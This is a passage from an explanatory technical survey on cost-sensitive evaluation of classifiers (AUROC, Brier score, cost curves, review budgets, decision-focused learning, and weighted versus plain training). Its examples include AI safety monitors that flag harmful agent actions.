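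Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reject Hand's criticism of AUROC. Hand assumes that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. Flach and colleagues consider this too optimistic, because the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. They instead draw *c* uniformly between 0 and 1 and set the threshold to the score of a randomly chosen case. Expected loss then falls linearly as AUROC rises, and the weights no longer depend on the detector.

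The proof is sound, but few developers behave like the user it describes. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, even a detector that ranks every case correctly has an expected loss of 1/4, all of it from badly placed thresholds. A developer who considers costs when setting a threshold will do better, so AUROC includes many mistakes that the developer would not make. *Threshold choice methods* extends the approach, averages the loss over a uniform range of operating conditions, and shows that each way of setting thresholds corresponds to a different metric. A fixed threshold gives the ordinary error rate, and a score threshold that follows the costs gives the Brier score. If users instead adjust the share of cases they flag, the result is AUROC.

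### Plotting the costs instead of averaging them

A curve can show how each detector performs at every cost ratio and leave the choice to the reader. Drummond and Holte's cost curve, as Flach and colleagues describe it, combines the cost ratio *k* and the base rate π into one number for the horizontal axis:

$$z = \frac{k\,\pi}{k\,\pi + (1-\pi)}$$

The vertical axis is the expected cost, rescaled so that it equals *z* × miss rate + (1 − *z*) × false alarm rate. Each threshold gives a straight line that runs from its false alarm rate at *z* = 0 to its miss rate at *z* = 1. The detector's cost curve follows the lowest of these lines at each value of *z*. This assumes that the best threshold is always used, so the curve gives a favourable estimate of the detector's cost.

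The line for flagging the higher group runs from 5% to 45% for Monitor D and from 44% to zero for Monitor E. The lines cross at *z* = 0.47, which at a base rate of 10% corresponds to the cost ratio of 7.9 found earlier. The same crossing can be converted to a cost ratio for any other base rate, if the error rates stay the same. If only 1% of actions were harmful, the ratio would be about 87. An ROC curve contains the same information, but a reader has to work out the costs from its slope.

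Decision curve analysis, the method from medical research, instead plots net benefit against the threshold probability. It holds the base rate fixed and adds lines for treating everyone and for treating no one. The curves of D and E cross at a threshold of 11%. At a threshold of 20%, E's net benefit is zero, so E is no better than having no monitor. At 5%, D is no better than flagging every action.

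A curve is enough to choose a detector if one is ahead throughout the plausible range of cost ratios. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers note in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (2017) that using a range complicates the analysis only when the ranking changes within it. If the plausible range is 20 to 1,000, E is ahead throughout, so nobody has to agree on a single ratio. If it is 4 to 19, the developer has to narrow the range, average over it or guard against the worst case.

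### The dispute over the Brier score

Assel and colleagues object to using the Brier score to choose between medical tests. In their main example, 20% of patients have a disease that is fatal if missed but easy to treat. One test catches 95% of cases and clears 50% of healthy patients. The other catches 50% and clears 95%. The second test has the better Brier score, 0.14 against 0.41, even though it misses half the patients who would die. At a threshold of 5%, where a miss is as bad as 19 unnecessary treatments, the first test has the higher net benefit, 0.169 against 0.098. Treating no one also has a much better Brier score (0.20) than treating everyone (0.80).

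These tests give only a yes or a no. If a yes counts as a prediction of 100% and a no as 0%, the Brier score is the error rate, so much of the example repeats the familiar argument against accuracy. But the Brier score still ranks the two tests in the same order when Assel and colleagues replace the extreme predictions with the actual frequency of disease after each result. They also find the problem in models that predict probabilities. A model that overestimates risk has a worse Brier score than one that underestimates it (0.171 against 0.154), but a higher net benefit at the 5% threshold.

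*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) defends the Brier score as a measure of how close predictions are to the true risks. If every prediction is off by 0.1, the expected score rises by 0.01, whether the predictions are too high or too low. For a patient with a true risk of 10%, a prediction of zero has an expected score of 0.100, and a prediction of 25% has a slightly worse one, 0.1125. Yet a doctor who treats patients when their risk is above 5% would correctly treat this patient if the prediction were 25% and wrongly do nothing if it were zero.

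Hoessly disagrees with Assel and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Hoessly recommends pairing the Brier score with measures of clinical usefulness such as net benefit. Assel and colleagues object only to using the Brier score to choose a test for patients, and they have used it themselves in the early stages of developing models.

Flores and colleagues reconcile the positions mathematically. The Brier score is an average of rescaled net benefit, so the fault lies in the range of the average, which includes cost ratios that no doctor would accept. They therefore average regret only over thresholds between a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b*. To calculate this bounded Brier score, one raises every prediction below *a* to *a*, lowers every prediction above *b* to *b*, and does the same to the outcomes 0 and 1. Writing clip for this operation,

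$$\text{average regret} = \frac{\text{average of } (y-\text{clip}(s))^2 - \text{average of } (y-\text{clip}(y))^2}{2\,(b-a)}$$

The second term is the squared error that clipping would create even for perfect predictions. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 this term is zero, and the result is half the ordinary Brier score. Clipping also removes differences between predictions on the same side of the range. If the range ends at 20%, predictions of 30% and 90% get the same score, because every user whose threshold is in the range would flag both cases.

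Flores and colleagues recreated the tests from the 2017 paper with a million simulated patients and averaged over thresholds from 5% to 20%. The sensitive test now has the better score, 0.12 against 0.18, and the overall ranking nearly matches net benefit at 5%. The exception is treating everyone, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%. Their probability models don't match the originals, since the model labelled as well calibrated has a worse Brier score than the one that underestimates risk. The result for the two yes-or-no tests is more reliable because it follows directly from their error rates.

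Flores and colleagues also give an example with real data. Guidelines disagree about the cancer risk at which women should consider the preventive drug tamoxifen, with suggested thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, or cost ratios from about 59 down to 32. Of the four models compared, one trained with a 2% threshold in mind had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. But it scored best between 1.66% and 3%, even with slightly different limits, so a developer using the ordinary score would have rejected the best model for this decision.

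The choice of limits can still determine which monitor scores better. Monitor D has lower average regret than E for cost ratios from 4 to 19 (0.045 against 0.050), but higher average regret for ratios from 9 to 99 (0.037 against 0.022). People can still disagree about costs when they use a bounded score, but they argue over two limits instead of one number, and anyone can read and challenge those limits. Averaging adds little if the limits are close together. Lombardo and colleagues show that weighted accuracy averaged over a narrow range is almost equal to its value at the midpoint.

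The base rate may be uncertain too. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the predictions to each base rate in a plausible range, then averages a cost-weighted score over that range.

### What researchers report

Few researchers use scores of this kind. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2024 conference papers and found that about 56% of the relevant papers at ICML and 61% at FAccT reported accuracy for yes-or-no classifiers. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning for health, 79% reported AUROC and 34% reported accuracy. Few papers used the Brier score or log loss as evaluation measures.

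Claude 3.5 Haiku read the papers, a stronger model checked the ones Haiku picked out, and the researchers checked only a handful. They found the counts for accuracy and AUROC reliable, but whether a paper used precision and recall as metrics was sometimes a matter of judgement. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the broad pattern. The survey covers published research, and companies may evaluate the classifiers they deploy differently.

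### When only K cases can be reviewed

So far, flagging one case hasn't affected whether any other is flagged. But a team with time to review exactly 50 of an agent's 1,000 actions has to take the 50 with the highest scores, instead of flagging everything above a fixed threshold. Each action it reviews then takes the place of another.

In this situation, the cost ratio no longer affects the ranking. Suppose the team reviews *K* actions, *P* actions are harmful in total and the team catches *TP* of them. There are then *K* − *TP* false alarms and *P* − *TP* misses, and their total cost is

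$$c\,(K - TP) + (1-c)\,(P - TP) = cK + (1-c)P - TP$$

Only the number of true positives, *TP*, depends on the monitor, so the best monitor is the one with the most harmful actions among its *K* highest-scored actions. Precision and recall among those *K* actions rank monitors the same way. People with the same review budget can therefore agree on the best monitor, however much they disagree about costs.

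Which monitor is better now depends on the review budget. With 50 reviews, Monitor D catches about 27 harmful actions and E catches 10. With 500, D catches 75 and E catches all 100. E is better for budgets above about 333 reviews, until the budget is large enough to review everything.

Flores and colleagues recommend AUROC when the budget is unknown or varies. Hand explains that AUROC ranks detectors by their average catch rate when every budget, from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything, is equally likely. That average is 72.5% for D and 75% for E. But a company that can review 1% of its agents' actions gains nothing from how well a monitor does when people review half of them. Measuring the catch rate at a few realistic budgets would be more useful.

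The company still has to consider costs when it decides how large the budget should be. The calculation also assumes that the team uses its whole budget. If only ten actions look suspicious enough to justify a person's time, the team should stop at ten, but deciding where to stop again requires a threshold and a cost ratio.

### One set of predictions for many users

A company may supply the same safety classifier to a children's homework service and a security research firm, for which errors have very different costs. If the classifier gives calibrated probabilities, each customer can apply its own threshold. Perfect calibration is hard to achieve, though, and more than most customers need. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* points out, a user with a threshold of 5% only needs cases scored above 5% to carry more than a 5% risk and cases scored below it to carry less.

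Decision calibration is one of several weaker requirements that theorists have developed. It requires predictions to be right on average within each group of cases that a user treats alike. Suppose a classifier gives half of the flagged requests a 10% risk and the other half a 30% risk, but the true risks are the other way round. A customer who blocks everything above 5% still blocks the right requests and correctly expects 20% of them to be harmful. A customer with a threshold of 20% would block the wrong half, so the guarantee covers only a stated set of users.

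Omniprediction concerns training. An omnipredictor is a single model whose outputs each user can convert into decisions for their own loss function. For every loss function in a stated family, those decisions must be nearly as good as those of the best model in a comparison class, even one trained for that loss alone. The developer doesn't need to know the costs in advance, but the guarantee is weak if no model in the comparison class performs well.

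U-calibration applies to forecasts made one after another for users whose losses the forecaster doesn't know. It requires that no user who follows the forecasts does much worse than if they had taken the best single action every time. This is a weak requirement for a monitor, because the best single action may be to let everything pass. But it protects every user, whereas forecasts that score well on average can still harm one of them.

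### Guarding against the worst case

A developer can choose the option with the smallest maximum regret instead of averaging over costs. For cost ratios from 4 to 19, the maximum regret from choosing E over D is equivalent to 175 false alarms, at a ratio of 4, compared with 500 from choosing D over E, at a ratio of 19. E is therefore the safer choice by this rule.

That result depends on the unit, because it treats a false alarm as equally bad at both ends of the range and lets the harm of a miss vary. If the harm of a miss is fixed and the harm of a false alarm varies, the largest loss from choosing E equals about 44 misses and the largest loss from choosing D about 26, so D is safer. Averages also depend on the unit. Flores and colleagues note that their scores have a clear meaning only if the harm of a miss stays the same across the range. A developer therefore has to decide whether the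 harm of a miss or the harm of a false alarm is uncertain.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, apply the same rule to a related problem. In their main analysis, the costs are known but the true risks are not, and the prediction model may have the wrong form. They choose the model and threshold together to limit worst-case regret relative to decisions based on the true risks. The usual threshold leaves no regret if the model is correct and data are unlimited, but it can do badly if the model is wrong. A different threshold may then partly make up for the model's errors. In their computations with wrong models, a well-chosen threshold often brought maximum regret close to zero when risk was known never to fall as a patient characteristic increased. Maximum regret was much larger without that knowledge. They say that much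 of the analysis also applies to unknown costs with small changes.

### Asking for costs and publishing them

People find it hard to state an exact cost ratio. Hand considers it difficult even in banking, where one might expect the figures to be available, partly because the cost of a bad loan depends on future economic conditions. But experts can often give plausible limits. Decision curve analysts set the lower limit at the risk below which treatment would do more harm than any realistic benefit could justify, and the upper limit at the risk above which no patient would ask for more certainty before accepting treatment. Assel and colleagues point out that a doctor can't use a risk prediction without making such a judgement.

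For a monitor, a developer could ask people how many harmless actions a person should check to stop one harmful action of a given kind. If checking is the only cost of a false alarm, the answer is the cost ratio. If a false alarm also halts the agent, the question has to include the lost work. Asking separately about a deleted test file and a leaked password would show whether one ratio can cover both. Some of the people asked should be those a miss would harm, since people who only pay for the reviews have a reason to give a low number.

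Anyone who publishes a score should report the range of cost ratios, who chose that range and which of the two costs stays fixed across it. If the developers chose the range after seeing the results, they should say so. Readers also need the base rate in the test, the base rate expected in use, the threshold and how the developers set it. If reviewers can check only a fixed number of cases, that number matters more than the cost ratio.

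The most useful thing a developer can report is the detector's catch rate and false alarm rate at a range of thresholds, with the number of cases behind each rate. Readers who disagree with the developer's assumed costs can then substitute their own and rank the detectors again. They can't do this with only an AUROC or an average cost, because detectors that make very different errors can have the same score.

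## Decision-focused learning, which scores a prediction by the decision it causes

A detector makes one prediction per case, and its user compares that prediction with a threshold. Many other decisions depend on several predictions at once. A delivery company may predict the travel time on every road in a city, then run a program that finds the quickest route. Best-of-N sampling also uses several predictions, the reward model's scores, to choose one response.

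Decision-focused learning trains and judges a model by how good the decisions based on its predictions are, whereas researchers usually train and judge models by how accurate the predictions are.

### Regret for an optimisation problem

Let *c* be the list of true costs, such as the travel time on each road, and let *ĉ* be the predicted costs. A decision *w* lists how much of each item to use, and *S* is the set of allowed decisions, such as all complete routes to the destination. The total cost of a decision, *c*<sup>⊤</sup>*w*, is the sum of each item's cost times the amount used. The optimiser returns *w*\*(*ĉ*), the allowed decision with the lowest predicted cost. The regret is

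$$\text{regret}(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) defines the SPO loss as the true cost of the decision made from the predictions minus the true cost of the best decision. When several decisions tie for the lowest predicted cost, the loss uses the one with the highest true cost. If it used the one with the lowest, a model could get a perfect score by predicting zero for everything, because all decisions would tie.

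Suppose two routes truly cost 10 and 12:

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Mean squared error | Chosen route | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 10 | 12 | | | |
| Predictor A | 4 | 6 | 36 | Route 1 | 0 |
| Predictor B | 11.5 | 11 | 1.6 | Route 2 | 2 |

Predictor A underestimates both costs by 6, which leaves their order unchanged. Predictor B is off by only 1.5 and 1, but it overestimates one cost and underestimates the other, which reverses their order.

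The same thing can happen when a model fits a whole dataset. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) describes a choice between two routes, one with a fixed cost of 1 and one whose cost depends on a feature *x*, such as the weather. The best choice changes at about *x* = 1. A straight line fitted by least squares follows the data closely but puts the change at *x* = 4, so it leads to the wrong route for every value in between. Another line fits the data much worse but puts the change in the right place.

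As with detectors, minimising regret is the same as maximising accuracy when every wrong choice is equally bad. For a reward model choosing between two responses, the accuracy to maximise is ranking accuracy.

A tester can calculate the regret of any finished predictor by running the optimiser on its predictions.

### Why regret is hard to train on, and how SPO+ helps

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, needs a loss that responds to small changes in the model, but regret rarely does. If Predictor B's estimate for Route 1 falls from 11.5 to 11.4, the optimiser still picks Route 2 and the regret stays at 2. The regret drops to zero only when the estimate falls below 11. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump.

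Elmachtoub and Grigas replace regret with SPO+, a loss that is never lower than regret and whose gradient points towards better decisions. They derive it in three steps, starting from *z*\*(*ĉ*), the lowest predicted cost of any allowed decision.

The optimiser only ever picks decisions whose predicted cost equals *z*\*(*ĉ*). For those decisions, subtracting *α* times the predicted cost and adding *α* times *z*\*(*ĉ*) changes nothing, whatever the number *α*. Elmachtoub and Grigas then take the maximum over all allowed decisions, which can only raise the result:

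$$\text{regret} \le \max_{w \in S}\{c^\top w - \alpha\,\hat c^\top w\} + \alpha\, z^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

They prove that this step loses nothing if *α* is free to take the best value for each case. In the second step they fix *α* at 2 for every case, which may raise the bound. In the third they replace *z*\*(*ĉ*) with *ĉ*<sup>⊤</sup>*w*\*(*c*), the predicted cost of the truly best decision, which can't be lower than the lowest predicted cost. The result is

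$$\text{SPO+} = \max_{w \in S}\{(c - 2\hat c)^\top w\} + 2\,\hat c^\top w^*(c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

For Predictor B, the first two steps leave the value at 2. The third step raises it to 3, because B's estimate for the truly best route is 0.5 above its lowest estimate and the formula doubles that difference.

In the two-route example, the SPO+ loss simplifies to max(0, 2 − 2*g*), where *g* is the predicted gap, meaning the predicted cost of Route 2 minus that of Route 1. Predictor A has a gap of 2 and a loss of zero, while Predictor B has a gap of −0.5 and a loss of 3. Predicting 11 for Route 1 and 11.5 for Route 2 would lead to the right route but still give a loss of 1, because the loss reaches zero only when the predicted gap is at least half the true gap.

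The slope comes from a second run of the optimiser, on the costs 2*ĉ* − *c*:

$$\text{gradient} = 2\,\big(w^*(c) - w^*(2\hat c - c)\big)$$

For B these costs are 13 and 10, so the optimiser picks Route 2. Route 1 is actually the best choice, so the gradient is +2 for the Route 1 prediction and −2 for the Route 2 prediction. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers the estimate for Route 1 and raises the one for Route 2.

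SPO+ is a substitute for regret, but Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising its expected value also minimises expected regret under three conditions: the model can represent any relationship, the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean, and a single decision is best at that mean. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Grigas, 2021) bounds how much regret can remain when SPO+ is close to its minimum.

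### Where decision-focused training lowered regret

Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey, compared ten decision-focused methods with plain prediction, which means training the model only to predict accurately. They used seven problems:

| Problem | Result against plain prediction |
|---|---|
| Shortest path on a 5 × 5 grid | Plain prediction was best when the model could fit the data. Nearly all decision-focused methods were better when it fitted badly. |
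| Shortest path on maps from the game Warcraft | All eight decision-focused methods that the researchers could run were better. |
| Investment portfolio | Plain prediction did very well. SPO+ was slightly better in most settings, and four methods were worse. |
| Scheduling jobs around electricity prices | SPO+ was among the best methods, but some others were worse than plain prediction. |
| Knapsack (choosing valuable items within a weight limit) | SPO+ and four other methods were better at every weight limit. Several others did badly at the higher limits. |
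| Matching papers that cite each other | A few methods were much better in some settings, but every method had a relative regret above 80%. |
| Choosing a subset of items | The data recorded the right choices instead of costs, so the researchers counted wrong choices. Most methods performed similarly. |

No method was best on every problem, though SPO+ was consistently strong. The four methods that did badly on portfolios were developed in work on linear constraints, but the portfolio problem has a quadratic limit on risk. On the Warcraft maps, plain prediction got worse as the maps grew, because an error of a given size had more chances to change the route. On the scheduling problem, SPO+ and three other methods took almost 100 times as long per pass through the training data as plain prediction did. Methods that mostly reused stored solutions were much faster.

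More recent work tries to get a useful gradient at lower cost. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, start from the gradient of squared error, which is proportional to the prediction error *ĉ* − *c*. They prove that, for smooth problems in which small changes don't alter which constraints bind, the gradient of regret is the same error after a filter:

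$$\nabla_{\hat c}\,\text{regret} = P\,(\hat c - c)$$

The matrix *P* removes the part of the error that can't change the decision and scales the rest by how easily the decision changes. The PEAR method calculates this by solving a small system of linear equations.

A choice between whole routes isn't smooth, so PEAR adds a small quadratic penalty that lets the optimiser split a trip between routes. Suppose the only binding constraint is that the two shares add up to one. Predictor A's errors are −6 and −6. Changing both predictions by the same amount can't change the split, so the filter removes the whole error. Predictor B's errors are 1.5 and −1, which average 0.25. Subtracting that average leaves 1.25 and −1.25 before scaling, so gradient descent moves the predictions in the same directions as SPO+ does. The remaining signal can be weak in such problems, in which case Lee and colleagues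 mix some of the removed error back in.

They tested PEAR on the 5 × 5 grid with a linear model and costs that followed a polynomial of the features. A higher degree means a more curved relationship, which a linear model fits less well. The table gives regret as a percentage of the lowest possible cost, averaged over five runs:

| Training method | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
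| Squared error | 0.14% | 1.97% | 6.56% | 15.43% |
| DBB | 0.51% | 2.13% | 7.00% | 14.83% |
| SPO+ | 0.12% | 0.76% | 2.28% | 4.40% |
| PEAR | 0.10% | 0.77% | 2.14% | 4.25% |

At degree 8, SPO+ and PEAR cut regret by more than two-thirds. The differences between them are smaller than the variation between runs. DBB, an older method that estimates gradients while treating the optimiser as a black box, did no better than squared error at most degrees, so training on decisions doesn't guarantee better decisions. Training took 6 to 9 seconds with squared error, 24 to 38 with PEAR and 42 to 49 with SPO+.

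The gains were smaller with noisy costs and on share portfolios. When Lee and colleagues multiplied each cost by random noise of up to 50% either way, regret at degree 8 was 20.7% for squared error, 10.5% for SPO+ and 10.4% for PEAR. On portfolios of large US companies' shares, regret was 90.8% for squared error and 85.4% for PEAR, but PEAR's results had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points across runs.

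In *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, Wan and Liu (2026) train a model without running the optimiser. Doubling every predicted cost never changes the decision, so they train the model to predict only the direction of the cost vector, meaning the costs' relative sizes. They give more weight to cases with larger true costs, because doubling every true cost doubles the regret. They report decisions about as good as those from leading methods, with training times shorter by orders of magnitude.

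### When accurate prediction is enough

Decision-focused learning is sometimes presented as a correction to a flaw in squared error. But when costs enter the objective linearly, minimising squared error can minimise expected regret too. For a decision *w* made after seeing the features *x*,

$$\mathbb{E}[c^\top w \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[c \mid x]^\top w$$

The expected cost of a decision depends only on the average cost of each item given the features. Predicting that average also minimises expected squared error, so a model that learns it leads to the best possible decisions from the same information.

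*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two routes. A main road always takes 30 minutes. A shortcut over a railway crossing takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 60 minutes on the tenth, an average of 24 minutes. A model trained on squared error would therefore predict 24, and the optimiser would correctly pick the shortcut. The prediction is wrong every day, but that doesn't matter if the goal is to minimise average journey time.

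The choice of accuracy measure does matter. Wan and Liu point out that minimising absolute error leads a model to predict the median instead of the mean. If the shortcut took 140 minutes on its bad days, its average would be 32 minutes but its median would still be 20. A model trained on absolute error would predict 20 minutes, making the shortcut look faster even though the main road is faster on average.

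Plain prediction falls short when the model can't represent the averages. A straight line can't follow a curve everywhere, so some errors remain after training. Squared error keeps them small overall, whereas SPO+ tends to leave them where they don't change the decision. This is why the gains in the grid experiments grew with the degree of the polynomial. Elmachtoub and Grigas found that least squares did slightly better on noisy data when the relationship was close to linear. Some theory suggests that plain training also learns faster when the model has the right form.

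Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, show that small prediction errors add regret in proportion to their square, on average across cases. A small error can change the decision only when two options have nearly equal costs, and such cases become rarer as the error shrinks. Even when the decision changes, it adds little regret because the options' costs are so close. Halving all the errors therefore cuts the added regret to about a quarter. The result assumes that costs vary smoothly from case to case, and it holds only for small errors.

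The argument for averages also fails when costs aren't linear. Suppose a shop's demand is equally likely to be 0 or 10 units, and each missed sale costs four times as much as each unsold unit. The shop should order 10 units, but a perfectly accurate forecast of average demand would lead it to order 5. Liu explains that uncertainty about the constraints causes a similar problem.

### When the decision changes

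A predictor that suits one decision may do badly on another. Suppose a train with a known cost of 8 is added as a third option alongside the two routes. Predictor A still estimates the routes at 4 and 6, so the optimiser picks Route 1 at a true cost of 10, with a regret of 2. Predictor B still estimates them at 11.5 and 11, so the optimiser picks the train, with a regret of zero. Predictor B now does better than Predictor A, although their predictions have not changed.

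A reward model has the same limitation. Because its scores have no fixed meaning, a service can use them to pick the best of four responses but not to decide whether that response is good enough to send.

Training on regret can make this problem worse, because prediction errors that don't change the current decision add no regret. In one illustration, Elmachtoub and Grigas fit two lines that lead to the right choice for every training example but look nothing like the data. They suggest mixing SPO loss with squared error to get more realistic predictions.

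Lee and colleagues tested what happens when the constraints change after training. When they swapped the start and end points on the grid, earlier decision-focused methods got much worse, which suggests that these models had learned particular routes instead of costs that carry over to new ones. Squared error held up best, and PEAR worsened less than the other decision-focused methods. Squared error was also the most robust in a portfolio test that newly allowed short-selling (betting that a share will fall). When the researchers tightened the weight limit in the knapsack problem, however, squared error deteriorated more than it had on the grid, and PEAR had the lowest regret among the decision-focused methods.

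Most decision-focused methods train a model so that the single decision it recommends is a good one. *DT²* (2026) instead trains a simulator to rank a given set of candidate policies correctly. This is more useful to a developer who has several finished systems and must choose which to deploy.

### Training on the worst cases

Low average regret can hide a few very bad decisions. Mandi, Berden and colleagues therefore minimise the average regret of the worst 10% of cases, a measure known as conditional value at risk. Their method, RESTRO, calculates the SPO+ loss *ℓ* of each case in a small batch and finds *η*, the loss that 90% of the batch falls below. It then multiplies each case's gradient by the weight

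$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ell/\eta - 1)}}$$

The number *β* controls how sharply the weight changes around *η*. If *β* is 10, a case whose loss is 20% above *η* has a weight of 0.88, and one whose loss is 20% below *η* has a weight of 0.12. After training, the optimiser still makes each decision from a single set of predictions, so decisions take no longer.

The researchers tested RESTRO on standard synthetic data and on a version with rare, severe costs. In the second version of the route problem, some roads cost a tenth of the usual amount in 80% of cases and three times the usual amount in the rest. The table gives the average regret of the worst 10% of test cases:

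| Problem | Squared error | SPO+ | RESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, standard costs | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Shortest path, rare severe costs | 5.36 | 11.04 | 5.07 |
| Knapsack, standard values | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Knapsack, rare severe losses of value | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.07 |

RESTRO made no difference on the standard data. On data with rare, severe costs, ordinary SPO+ had about twice the tail regret of squared error, so training on average decision quality made the worst decisions worse. The researchers attribute this to SPO+ weighting all cases equally, but squared error does too. Part of the reason may be that these costs are far from symmetric, so the guarantee for SPO+ doesn't cover them. On the route problem, RESTRO's advantage over squared error is within the variation between runs, and the researchers designed the data so that the best decisions on average would differ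 from the best ones in the tail.

Minimising the worst regrets can also lead to a different choice from minimising the worst costs. Mandi, Berden and colleagues show this by replacing the shortcut with a route that normally takes 40 minutes but takes only 5 on one day in ten, when a tunnel is open. The main road still takes 30 minutes. Its largest regret is 25 minutes, on the day the tunnel is open, while the tunnel route's is 10 minutes, on all the other days. Minimising the worst 10% of regrets therefore favours the tunnel route, even though it is slower on average. Minimising the worst 10% of travel times favours the main road. A developer mainly concerned about a rare disaster should look at the worst costs, because a large regret may only mean missing an unusually good outcome.

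## Whether a model should also be trained on the costs

A developer who ranks monitors by cost still has to choose a loss to train them on. One option is weighted training, which multiplies the loss on each training case by the cost of getting that case wrong. The other is to train on an ordinary loss, such as log loss, and account for the costs afterwards by adjusting the predicted probabilities or moving the threshold. In practice, weighted training can produce a model that does worse even by the weighted measure, although it targets what the developer cares about more directly.

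### Chest X-rays with a weight of 99 to 1

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared the two options on image classifiers. They took 91,324 chest X-rays, each with a single label (one of fourteen diseases or "no finding"), and trained neural networks to assign a probability to each label. In the main comparison, an X-ray showing pneumonia counted 99 times as much as any other, because missing pneumonia can threaten a patient's life while a false alarm is an inconvenience.

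Some networks had these weights in their training loss. Others trained on ordinary log loss, and the researchers applied the weights to the finished predictions. If *q*<sub>y</sub> is the predicted probability of label *y* and *w*<sub>y</sub> is its weight, the adjusted prediction is

$$p_y = \frac{w_y\,q_y}{\sum_j w_j\,q_j}$$

For example, a 5% chance of pneumonia means odds of 5 to 95. The weights turn these into 495 to 95, or 84%.

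The researchers trained each kind of network five times, with 40 passes through the data, and judged both by their weighted loss on test images. They scaled the weights so that a network that used only how common each label was would have the same loss either way. For pneumonia, plain training followed by adjustment did better after every pass and in every run.

They repeated the comparison with other lung and heart conditions, and with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. For the photographs they fine-tuned a vision transformer, a network that had already trained on a larger collection. It was almost perfect on most classes, so they gave the 99-to-1 weight to the hardest one in each collection, cats and maple trees. The table shows averages over five runs, using the best result that each run reached on the test images:

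| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, plain training then adjustment | Reduction in loss | Gain in correct labels, counted by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Every X-ray label, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 4.0% |
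| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

In every row except infiltration, the worst plain run had a lower loss than the best weighted run. The rarity row shows results for a common remedy for unbalanced data, which is to weight each class in inverse proportion to its frequency.

The last column is the closest to decision-weighted loss, because it scores the label the classifier picks. The gains there are smaller, since a better probability often leads to the same label. The 27% reduction for cats changed almost no labels. Three of the four researchers had also found only small differences in earlier work on yes-or-no pneumonia classifiers. The gap may therefore be small for safety classifiers and monitors that make yes-or-no judgements.

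Plain training did better than weighted training only because its predictions were adjusted. Without the adjustment, the plain pneumonia networks had a much higher weighted loss than the ones trained with weights. A developer who compared the weighted networks with unadjusted plain ones would wrongly conclude that the weights had helped the network learn.

### Why heavy weights can weaken learning

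Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things a classifier learns in training, how to tell cases apart and which prediction to give for each kind of case. The cost weights correctly change which prediction it gives, but they can reduce how much the loss falls when the classifier gets better at telling cases apart.

Suppose there are two classes, with weights of 1.98 for pneumonia and 0.02 for healthy, and the network can't tell apart the X-rays in a group where half the patients have pneumonia. The best predicted probability of pneumonia for the group is 50% under ordinary log loss and 99% under weighted loss. Now suppose the network could learn a feature that splits the group into halves, one where 20% of patients have pneumonia and one where 80% do. Ordinary log loss would fall by 0.193, from 0.693 to 0.500. Under weighted loss, the best predictions for the halves would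 be 96% and 99.7%, and the loss would fall by only 0.008, from 0.056 to 0.048.

Gradient descent learns features by reducing the loss, so the weighted network has a much weaker signal to learn from. It already predicts close to 100% for the pneumonia cases, which leaves little error to correct. Its predictions for the healthy cases are badly wrong, but those cases have almost no weight. Multiplying both weights by the same number wouldn't help, because engineers would have to lower the learning rate to match.

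The effect can reverse at very low probabilities, as Autor and colleagues acknowledge. If a feature splits a group with a 1% risk into halves with risks of 0.2% and 1.8%, weighted loss falls by 0.0041, while ordinary log loss falls by only 0.0037. A monitor for rare harms makes many of its close decisions in this range, so the explanation is weaker there.

Overfitting may also have contributed to the pneumonia result. Only about 0.3% of the training images, roughly 190, showed pneumonia, and a 99-to-1 weighting gives them nearly a quarter of the total weight. Accidental features of those few images could therefore have a large influence on the model. This can't explain the CIFAR results, where every class has the same number of images.

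### When training on decisions does better

Decision-focused training did much better than plain training in the earlier route experiments where a linear model had to predict nonlinear costs. Theory helps explain both this result and why plain training did better on the X-rays.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to fit a model of an uncertain quantity, such as demand for a product. Plain estimation uses maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Integrated training picks the parameters that would have led to the lowest-cost decisions on the observed data.

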